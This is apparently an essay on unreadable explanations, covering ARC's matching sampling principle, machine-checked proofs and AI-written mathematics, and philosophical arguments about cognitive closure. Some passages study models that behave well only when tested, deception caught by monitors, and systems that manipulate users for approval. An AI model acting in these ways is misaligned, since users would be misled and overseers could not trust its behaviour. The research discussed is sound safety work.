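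ARC has made little progress on this idea. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has managed to turn it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has organised its work around a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that an algorithm with the right explanation of a network can use the network's structure to estimate its average behaviour at least as well as random testing can, in about the same computing time.

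In ARC's notation, a network $M$ has weights $\theta$ and receives a context $c$, which sets the question, and a random input $x$. An estimator $G$ gets the weights, the context and an explanation $\pi$. The principle requires

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \leq \varepsilon^2 \, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

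The right-hand side is the average squared error of testing the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs. The estimator may use about as much time as that test, and the explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. For a network with a trillion weights, a person reading one number per second would need over 31,000 years to read an explanation of that length.

If there were only one question, the explanation could contain the answer, much as some descriptions in Singh's experiments contained the answers to the development tests. The context prevents this because an explanation that has to work for many random questions must contain something more general.

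ARC also requires the estimator to be mechanistic, meaning that it must derive its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the average output is zero according to the explanation, but the estimator tries 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and the output is 1 each time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$, which is practically zero for large $n$. This guards against networks that behave well only in tests, though it seems perverse. If the output really is always 1, there should be a reason, and the explanation has to include it. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle as a whole.

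An estimator that only matched the accuracy of random sampling would not be good enough for estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. If it had to be as accurate as a million samples, it could always answer zero and still meet that requirement for any event rarer than one in a million. ARC expects an estimator that can match sampling on every network to do far better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure. It has given examples to support this expectation but hasn't shown that it is correct.

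The principle also doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation. ARC gives the example of a training process that tries many random sets of weights and keeps one with unusually high outputs. An explanation can include this fact, but the estimator can't quickly confirm it. Requiring explanations that the estimator can verify would multiply its allowed running time by the number of weights, which ARC doubts would be feasible in practice. People can use a proof file to check a result they don't understand, but with ARC's explanations they would have to rely on the procedure that produced the explanations, supported by a general guarantee that it works well on average over training runs.

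### What the estimators can do so far

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report ARC's most complete result in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a simple network in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The researchers gave MLPs random weights and estimated their average output over random inputs without running them on any inputs. Their algorithm calculates how the activations in each layer are distributed, starting with averages and the relations between pairs of units. More accurate versions add relations among three or four units.

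A layer of 256 units has about 2.8 million such numbers for groups of three, counting groups that repeat a unit. An unread explanation might resemble this list, in which each number has a definite meaning but there are too many for anyone to take in.

For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as random sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the versions that tracked groups of four did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed number of layers, their method beats sampling if the layers are wide enough, though the proof covers only certain kinds of units. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but other steps take up most of the algorithm's running time.

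The method did especially well on rare events. It used about as much computation as taking 5,695 random samples, which is of little use for events much rarer than one in 5,695. Its typical error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat every alternative the researchers tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

But a network with random weights has no learned structure to explain, so in ARC's terms, $\pi$ is empty. The experiment therefore tests the algorithm that would use an explanation, but with no explanation as input. When the researchers used the method to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because its guarantees don't extend to partly trained networks.

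Among trained networks, ARC has got furthest with those that have one very wide hidden layer and in which training changes only the second set of weights. The explanation would consist of large tables of coefficients that a program collects during training. ARC reported substantial progress on this case in 2025 but no full solution. It had also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small trained language models. According to ARC's overview, a method inspired by heuristic explanations beat plain sampling but did not beat methods that search for inputs that cause the rare output.

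### Are the best explanations also the most readable?

The work on compact proofs gives some reason to doubt that useful explanations must be unreadable. Gross's team obtained short proofs by first understanding the network in ordinary terms, as a device that attends to large numbers and copies them. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) derive a condition under which compressing a model's structure, without changing what it computes, is guaranteed to make explanations more concise and closer to human concepts. ARC also suspects that compression is the best way to express a network's structure. If so, searching for good machine explanations could lead towards readable ones.

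But an explanation can become much shorter and still be far too long for anyone to read. Compressing a trillion weights a thousandfold would leave a billion numbers. Gross's networks have only about 8,300 weights, yet the researchers couldn't find a short account of how the copying works. Each proof combines a mathematical argument, which people wrote and can follow, with a much longer record of millions of arithmetic operations that nobody reads. People could understand the structure of such a proof and leave the rest to a machine. For large networks, this seems more plausible than either full human understanding or none.

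### Finding the explanation

Even if every network has a good explanation, finding it could take an infeasible amount of computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that a formal definition of an explanation and a program to verify one would turn finding explanations into a search problem with an easily computed score. ARC also expects the obstacles to its plans to affect ordinary mechanistic interpretability in much the same way.

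The definition is still missing. ARC's *Research update* on estimators of this kind rejected accuracy as a way to formalise one of the basic properties they should have, and left open what the right formulation is. The matching sampling principle also doesn't use the verifier that the reply relied on.

Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, nobody could realistically work out how it works by analysing it after training. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, by recording each new piece of structure as it forms. ARC estimates that this might take about as much computation as the training itself, which it considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. Developers would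 have to run the procedure from the start of training, so it might not help with networks they had already trained.

ARC's 2026 overview describes many of the ideas in this work as half-baked. It says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

### Explaining the wrong things

An explanation of limited length could describe a model's grammar and general knowledge in detail and miss the few weights behind a rare disaster. In 2024, ARC listed this as an open problem called capacity allocation, and hoped for a measure of quality that would reward detail only where it mattered. The matching sampling principle makes the choice of what to cover less pressing. A single explanation as long as the network has to cover all of the network's structure, and the estimator uses its own computing time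 for details that have no structure. But the principle measures accuracy on average over random questions, so an explanation could satisfy it and still fail on the question a developer cares about most.

A related problem is deciding which facts an explanation can assume. Chess players value a queen at about nine pawns from long experience, and nobody has a short derivation of this from the rules. If an explanation can include such regularities without deriving them, it could also include the claim that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which is what needs explaining.

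ARC answers by treating the model differently from the world that supplies its data. It is willing to learn facts about the world from samples, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, because nobody has optimised the world to deceive us. The exception is data that somebody has tampered with. ARC does not allow learning from samples of the model's own behaviour, which closes the loophole but makes the task enormous. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean estimating how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

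### Deciding what counts as a bad output

In the example of the three conditions, $10^{-18}$ is the probability that the detector reports a catastrophe, which is the probability of an actual catastrophe only if the detector is right. People have to decide what the detector should look for, and a model more capable than the detector might produce harmful outputs that the detector doesn't recognise. ARC suggests building the detector from many copies of an existing language model that investigate each output at length. ARC hopes to catch the remaining deception with anomaly detection, a part of the programme that is now a low priority.

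People's own judgement can also go wrong. A system that optimises for approval might learn to influence its users instead of helping them. ARC tentatively proposes that the system act on the user's current preferences and, on hard questions, defer to what the user would later conclude. The system would then have to distinguish making the world better from making the user believe it is better, which ARC's overview describes as an unsolved technical problem. The overview also calls the question of what to align a system to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

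## What do machine-checked proofs show about explanations too long to read?

ARC's explanations would be too long for people to read, and ARC doubts that even the program using them could verify them. Since 1976, mathematicians have also relied on arguments that nobody can read in full, but they have found good ways to check those arguments. A proof gives reasons why a statement must be true, so these proofs show what people can and can't get from an explanation that only a machine has read in full.

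### Two proofs nobody has read in full

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Regions that touch only at a corner don't count as neighbours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

The plan of Appel and Haken's proof is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest regions. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that any such map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that if a map containing one of these arrangements needed five colours, some smaller map would need five as well. But the map they started with was the smallest that needed five, so no map needs five colours.

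People did the first part by hand, over hundreds of pages. The computer did the second part, which took over a thousand hours. Some mathematicians rejected the proof because nobody could repeat the computer's calculations by hand. But the part done by hand had mistakes. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student who had checked about 40% of that part for his thesis, found a significant error, which Appel and Haken later repaired.

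Other mathematicians shortened the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a formal version of this shorter proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. His version covers the part done by hand and includes a proof that the program for testing the arrangements works correctly.

In the four-colour proof, people wrote the main argument and left the cases to a machine, as Gross's team later did for small neural networks. Heule, Kullmann and Marek left much more to the machine in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016). A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers for which $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule and colleagues studied whether the numbers from 1 to $n$ can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean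 triple. They proved that this is possible for $n = 7,824$ but not for $n = 7,825$.

For 7,824, they could publish a split that works, which a computer can check in a second. For 7,825, they had to rule out all $2^{7825}$ ways of splitting the numbers. They first removed numbers that could not affect the result, which left 3,745. Because the two groups are interchangeable, they could assume 2,520 was in the first group. They then divided the problem into a million cases and each case into thousands more. A cluster of 800 processor cores finished in about two days.

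The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. At 25 characters per second, a person would need about 250,000 years to read it. Heule and colleagues published a compressed 68-gigabyte certificate that anyone can use to reconstruct and check the full proof.

### How a small program checks a huge proof

The program that found this proof is a SAT solver. It takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and searches for values that satisfy all of them. If it finds none, it can write out a proof that none exist, in a format that a much simpler program can check. Heule and colleagues illustrate the format with eight conditions on four variables:

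| Conditions 1 to 4 | Conditions 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| 1. $a$ or $b$ or not $c$ | 5. $a$ or $c$ or $d$ |
| 2. not $a$ or not $b$ or $c$ | 6. not $a$ or not $c$ or not $d$ |
| 3. $b$ or $c$ or not $d$ | 7. not $a$ or $b$ or $d$ |
| 4. not $b$ or not $c$ or $d$ | 8. $a$ or not $b$ or not $d$ |

The proof that nothing satisfies all eight has three main steps:

1. **Add "not $a$".** The checker confirms that any solution with $a$ true would still be a solution if $a$ were false. Only conditions 1, 5 and 8 could fail after the switch. Condition 1 would fail if $b$ were false and $c$ true. But if $a$ and $c$ are true, condition 6 makes $d$ false, and condition 7 then makes $b$ true. The checker rules out the failure of conditions 5 and 8 in the same way.
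2. **Add "$b$".** The checker supposes that $b$ is false. As $a$ is false too, condition 1 makes $c$ false, condition 5 makes $d$ true, and condition 3 fails. So $b$ must be true.
3. **Declare a contradiction.** With $a$ false and $b$ true, condition 8 makes $d$ false, condition 5 makes $c$ true, and condition 4 fails.

The checker only follows forced consequences, and it uses the same few rules however long the proof is. Finding the proof is much harder. Solvers are complicated programs that use shortcuts and guesses about where to look first, and they may contain bugs. But if a bug makes the solver write an invalid step, the checker will reject it. Readers therefore have to trust the checker, the computer it runs on, and the translation of the original problem into conditions, but not the solver.

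People can further reduce the need for trust by proving these parts correct. A few years after the Pythagorean triples proof, Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp stated the problem in the proof assistant that Gonthier had used. They proved that the conditions express the problem correctly, then built a checker and proved it correct too. The proof assistant relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every step. Lean, the proof assistant that AI companies mostly use, works the same way.

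### Does an unreadable proof give mathematical knowledge?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing what counts as mathematical knowledge. Proofs had traditionally been convincing, possible to formalise, and surveyable, meaning that a person could go through the whole argument. No one had surveyed the proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians believed the theorem partly because a machine had produced a certain result, much as physicists rely on experiments. Tymoczko concluded that they knew it partly through experience, whereas philosophers had usually held that mathematicians know theorems by reasoning alone.

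Tymoczko imagined a community of mathematicians with a brilliant colleague from Mars called Simon. At first, Simon proves many new theorems with proofs the others can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them to follow, and they begin to accept "Simon says" as a reason. Tymoczko thought we have better grounds for trusting computers than these mathematicians have for trusting Simon, but that an appeal to a computer has the same form as an appeal to Simon.

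Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is one way to check it, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs but didn't change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that experience had always played a role in proofs. Anyone who does a long calculation on paper relies on having copied each figure correctly, and few mathematicians repeat every calculation in the papers they cite.

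The history of the four-colour problem supports them, because it shows that mathematicians can miss a mistake even in a short, readable proof. Alfred Kempe published such a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Certificates also weaken the comparison with Simon. If Simon had to write his proofs in a form that a small program could check, his colleagues could verify his results without trusting him. But they would learn much less from these proofs than from his earlier ones, which included methods they could use elsewhere.

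### Knowing that and knowing why

Someone who trusts the checker knows that the Pythagorean split becomes impossible at 7,825, but not why there instead of at 9,000. She also can't use the proof to work out what would happen with three groups. Heule and colleagues conjecture that there is a limit for any number of groups, but their enormous proof for two groups didn't settle this. They write that, from a human point of view, proofs from SAT solvers are "a giant heap of random information".

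Comprehension is therefore almost entirely missing. The four-colour proof offers more, because a person who knows its plan understands why a finite list of arrangements can settle the question for infinitely many maps. But to see why each arrangement on the list passes its test, that person has to go through the cases.

Some truths may have no simple reason behind them, but the length of a proof is poor evidence for this.

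### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

If 11 pigeons go into 10 holes, at least two of them must share. To state this for a SAT solver, we need a variable $p_{ij}$ for each pigeon $i$ and hole $j$, which makes 110 variables. Eleven conditions say that each pigeon is in at least one hole. For each hole, 55 more say that no two pigeons share it. The total number of conditions is

$$11 + 10 \times \binom{11}{2} = 561.$$

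The solver has to prove that they can't all hold. A standard method is resolution, whose single rule infers "$A$ or $B$" from "$x$ or $A$" and "not $x$ or $B$". Armin Haken, Wolfgang Haken's son, proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. With enough holes, no computer could finish writing one out. Each line of such a proof concerns particular pigeons in particular holes, and resolution has no compact way to express how many pigeons there are.

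Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that a richer system, extended resolution, has short proofs. It lets the proof introduce new variables as abbreviations. Cook used them to remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. We take away pigeon 11 and hole 10, and if another pigeon was in hole 10, we move it to the hole that pigeon 11 has just left. The new variable for pigeon $i$ in hole $j$ is

$$q_{ij} = p_{ij} \text{ or } (p_{i,10} \text{ and } p_{11,j}).$$

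If no two pigeons shared a hole before, none share one now, and the problem has shrunk to 10 pigeons and 9 holes. Eight more rounds leave two pigeons and one hole, which is impossible without sharing. The whole proof adds 330 variables, and its length grows only as a fixed power of the number of holes.

A person needs only the sentence "there are more pigeons than holes." The same sentence works for a million pigeons, while a resolution proof for 11 pigeons doesn't cover 12. The sentence is short because the reader already has the concept of number. Unlike the new terms in Lage's experiments, a familiar concept can replace an astronomical number of steps.

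So a proof can be unreadable because its language is limited, even when the fact it proves is simple. This might be true of the Pythagorean triples proof. Heule and colleagues point out that its format is about as powerful as extended resolution. But solvers mostly add conditions that plain resolution could also derive, and they seldom invent useful abbreviations. Nobody has shown that the shortest proof is anywhere near 200 terabytes long, though nobody has found a short one, and there may not be one.

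### Explaining a solution step by step

Solvers also produce explanations for their own use. When a solver reaches a dead end, it identifies which earlier choices led there and records a new condition that rules out the combination, so that it does not repeat it. Researchers often call the reasons behind such deductions explanations, and the new conditions make up much of the certificate. These conditions are hard for a person to use, because one may involve dozens of variables and depend on thousands of earlier conditions.

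Bart Bogaerts, Emilio Gamba and Tias Guns designed explanations for people in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (2020). Their examples are logic grid puzzles, in which the player uses clues to match, say, diners to the pasta they ordered. Someone who was stuck on the pasta puzzle had sent it to them, wondering whether it had a correct solution. A solver's answer would have shown whether it did, but the person also needed to know how to reach the solution.

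Their program divides the solution into steps of the form

$$E \text{ and } S \Rightarrow N,$$

where $E$ is a set of facts the player has already established, $S$ is a set of clues or rules, and $N$ is what follows from them. At each point many steps are possible, and the program looks for an easy one, which usually means one that combines few facts and few clues. If a step is still too hard, the program can explain it with a smaller sequence that assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction. The search for easy steps can take far more computation than solving the puzzle.

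It isn't obvious which steps people find easy. A follow-up study, *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025), gives the example of two steps that use different facts and rules to show that the same Sudoku cell contains a 6. It aims to learn from people's preferences how much each feature of a step should count. *Solving Logic Grid Puzzles with an Algorithm that Imitates Human Behavior* (2019) avoids the translation by using a solver that works as a person would and explains each deduction as it goes.

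This approach suits puzzles because designers make them for people to solve, so they usually have a fairly short solution made of easy steps. The steps in the Pythagorean triples proof are also easy, but there are far too many for a person to follow. Choosing easier steps would help only if it also made the proof vastly shorter.

### The proofs OpenAI released in 2026

Language models can now write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

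Most of the main results came without a formal proof. Roughly 42% have Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's description of the collection, quoted in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). The proportion may be lower in some fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

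The same article reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. The false claim could not have been proved in Lean unless its formal statement was also wrong.

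At the end of November, 719 manuscripts remained. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unverified proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the results.

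### What mathematicians learned from them

The most enthusiastic reactions were to the results themselves. The mathematician Steven Strogatz picked out one about multiplying tables of numbers. For $n$-by-$n$ tables, the number of operations grows roughly as a power of $n$, and the manuscript lowers the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University thought a new result on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, would have earned a human author a Fields Medal. Other mathematicians can use results like these without understanding the proofs, provided the proofs are correct.

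Learning from the proofs has been harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI slop and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of how the papers he read cited other people's work. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He said the paper was so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Infobae cites mathematicians who expect that understanding all the material could take months or years.

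Some of this difficulty comes from bad writing, which people can correct. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), written with the help of AI, reports that its drafts tended to give correct arguments whose structure the reader had to reconstruct, and that its author tried to make the final version readable. People also edited OpenAI's paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability, and the company says it will fund workshops on understanding major results produced by AI. It is too early to say how many of the proofs contain ideas that people can use elsewhere.

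### More AI reviewers are not a certificate

When a result has no formal proof, other language models can review the written argument. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports on OSVerify, a tool that uses language models to referee papers. OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, several leading models found no error in 12 rounds of checks on a draft proof of a conjecture that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the draft.

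Similarly, several AI reviews of the equidistribution paper found no gaps in its argument, but gaps appeared within two days once its author asked GPT-5.6-Sol to write the paper out in Lean. Lean does not accept a proof with a missing step, even if the argument could persuade a human or machine reviewer.

### When the paper and the certificate differ

A formal proof can establish a theorem without confirming the argument in the accompanying paper. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The model had proved that a smooth solution to the equations can stop being smooth in a finite time. OpenAI published a long paper and a Lean proof, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

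Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they differ. They explain how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The model used the correct one, and Lean accepted the proof. Somebody who knew only that Lean had approved the formalisation might have concluded that the original argument was right.

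In the Navier–Stokes paper, one estimate requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate has a different form in Lean and follows from a substantially different argument. Such differences are predictable, because AI systems writing formal proofs revise the Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the code with the paper. If the written argument contains a mistake, the AI system has to depart from it to succeed.

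Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a reader who wants to know why the equations break down will probably read the paper, whose reasons Lean has not verified. People who read a model's chain of thought are in a similar position.

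### Someone still has to read the statement

Even a perfect checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. If the program that listed the Pythagorean triples had included 3, 4 and 6 by mistake, the solver might have found that the split becomes impossible at some smaller number, and the checker would have approved the proof. Gonthier had to define "map" and "border" formally. If his definition had treated regions that meet at a corner as neighbours, the statement would have been false, because any number of regions can meet at one point, like slices of a pizza.

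A formal statement can also be true but too weak, for example because it makes an assumption that the original theorem doesn't. This happened with the equidistribution paper. After eight days, GPT-5.6-Sol had formalised almost all of it, and Lean accepted the result. The author then compared the result with the manuscript and found that two branches of the main theorem still depended on extra assumptions that didn't follow from the paper's own. Further work removed these extra assumptions.

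Reading the statement takes much less work than reading the proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites Kallel and El Louadi's analysis of another release of AI-written results, in which the statements a person has to audit are a small fraction of the checked proof. But a statement may rest on many definitions, and only a specialist can judge whether they mean what they should. OpenAI also says it has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of modern physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considers it. If there were a Lean proof, the committee could leave checking the steps to Lean's kernel, but it would still have to decide whether the formal definition captured what mathematicians mean by the theory's existence.

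Experienced people make mistakes in formal theorem statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers formalised the main results of 50 papers from this leading journal and reviewed them by hand. Language models then found mistakes in the formal statements for 11 of the papers. For seven others, the theorem as printed was false because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of errors in its statements by October 2026.

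The models were good at finding these errors, so people may come to rely on machines to read statements too. In the *Annals* project, the researchers still reviewed the models' findings themselves, because a formal statement is wrong when it differs from what somebody meant, and Lean has no record of what they meant.

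## Could an explanation be beyond human comprehension in principle?

The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is beyond human comprehension only in practice, because of its length. Decades before anyone considered explanations between machines, philosophers were arguing about whether some explanations are beyond people in principle, whatever aids they have. Most of them were thinking about animals, brains and the history of physics.

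### Cognitive closure

One argument for a limit in principle concerns the concepts that a mind can form. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. A monkey presumably can't form the concept of an electron, for example, but electrons are no less real for that. His general argument has three premises:

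1. Other animals can't form some of the concepts that correctly describe the world.
2. The human mind is also a biological product, with its own abilities and blind spots.
3. Nothing guarantees that the concepts people can form include all those needed to explain the world.

He concludes that some true explanations may be beyond human comprehension. He builds on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguishes problems, which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) report in *The end of science?* that Chomsky considers it a truism, for anyone who accepts modern biology, that human cognition has limits.

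The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be thoughts that people are "unequipped to think". He didn't think this argument depended on evolution. His reasoning also applies to machines. If their structure differs from ours, machines and people might each have thoughts that the other can't.

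Hardly anyone disputes that monkeys can't understand electrons, but that may tell us little about the limits of human understanding. Boudry and colleagues raise the possibility that people differ from other animals as a computer differs from an adding machine. An adding machine has rigid limits, while a computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory.

The premise about human blind spots is more plausible for a brain working alone than for one with tools. People can't see ultraviolet light, but instruments can convert it into something they can see. Writing, mathematics and other people similarly extend what a person can think. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. They might have reasoned that humans could never understand curved space-time or quantum physics, because humans had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak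 gravity. Human biology has hardly changed since then, yet physicists have accurate theories of both.

So a brain may be able to understand a subject it is poorly suited to. But the example doesn't prove that people can understand every subject, because the history of science records the problems that people solved and can't include any that nobody could even state.

The third premise is hard to deny, but as McGinn acknowledges, it shows only that something may be beyond human comprehension. To show that something actually is, he needs an example, and he chooses consciousness.

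### Is consciousness an example?

McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls $P$, explains how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that people cannot form the concept of $P$. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. The senses show us the brain, but they present things in space, and he thinks no arrangement of things in space could help us understand how the brain is conscious.

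Scientists can also infer properties they don't observe, but they introduce such properties to explain what they do observe. McGinn argues that scientists can explain physical observations of the brain without appealing to consciousness, so these observations will never lead anyone to the property that explains consciousness.

If McGinn is right, greater intelligence would not help, because the obstacle is the way people form concepts. In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, a review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, Fodor remarks that we may not be smart enough for the problem, or may be "smart in the wrong way". A mind that formed its concepts differently might find the answer easily. McGinn calls closure relative if some possible mind could solve the problem and absolute if none could, and he leaves open which applies to consciousness. An explanation that machines could grasp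 and people could not would require relative closure.

One weak point in McGinn's argument is the step about inference, which considers only what follows from observing the brain. Researchers can also record people's brain activity while the people describe their experiences, then look for a theory that accounts for both. McGinn's argument doesn't rule this out.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) objects that McGinn uses "understanding" in two senses: having an accurate theory of part of the world, and finding a theory intuitive. McGinn concludes that people can't reach the true theory of consciousness, but much of his evidence is that the subject bewilders us. Quantum mechanics also bewilders physicists, yet they use it to make extremely accurate predictions. The objection works well against McGinn's remarks about bewilderment, but less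 well against his argument about inference, which concerns the concepts people can form and not how they would feel about them.

Boudry and colleagues illustrate the two senses with the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, although they probably can't picture one the way they picture a cube. They can still answer what-if questions about tesseracts and teach others to do the same. By those tests they comprehend tesseracts, so being unable to picture something doesn't put it beyond comprehension.

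Intuition can also improve. Students of quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics at first, but experts often sense that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect any limit to human understanding to slow progress gradually rather than stop it abruptly.

They also place the burden of proof on McGinn, who would have to show that no combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, could bring people any closer to understanding consciousness. Nobody could show this, but that only leaves the question open, and Boudry and colleagues accept that people may never fully comprehend some theories.

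They also see a paradox in his position, because to know that consciousness is beyond us, he would have to know more about it than his own view allows. McGinn (2021), *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, draws a distinction that helps with part of this paradox. Someone can believe on general grounds that the tallest man in the world is over eight feet tall without knowing anything about him. Similarly, people could believe that some property of the brain explains consciousness without having any concept of that property. But they can't tell whether people will ever reach an explanation if they know only that there is one, just as someone who knows only that there is a tallest man can't tell whether she will ever meet him.

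### Steps that nobody can follow

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person doesn't know all the steps that matter to the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to people, because no human can examine and justify every step of such fast and complex calculations.

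He writes that no person or group can follow these calculations "in practice", and his reasons concern speed and complexity, although the word "impossible" suggests a limit in principle. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which suits a practical limit better than a sharp line does.

Opacity also depends on which steps matter. Suppose a program adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to a billion. Nobody could follow a billion additions. But if we pair 1 with 1,000,000,000, then 2 with 999,999,999 and so on, we get 500 million pairs that each add up to 1,000,000,001. The total is therefore

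$$500{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}001 = 500{,}000{,}000{,}500{,}000{,}000.$$

Anyone who sees this understands the result without following the program. Humphreys similarly accepts that a simulation would no longer be opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations behind it, though for many simulations nobody has found any.

Conversely, a complete record of a process may not explain it, even to a machine that can read the whole record. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce only a "mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A machine reading the tape would have the same difficulty unless it had those concepts.

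### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He calls this unexplainability. His definition of incomprehensibility amounts to nearly the same thing, that no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

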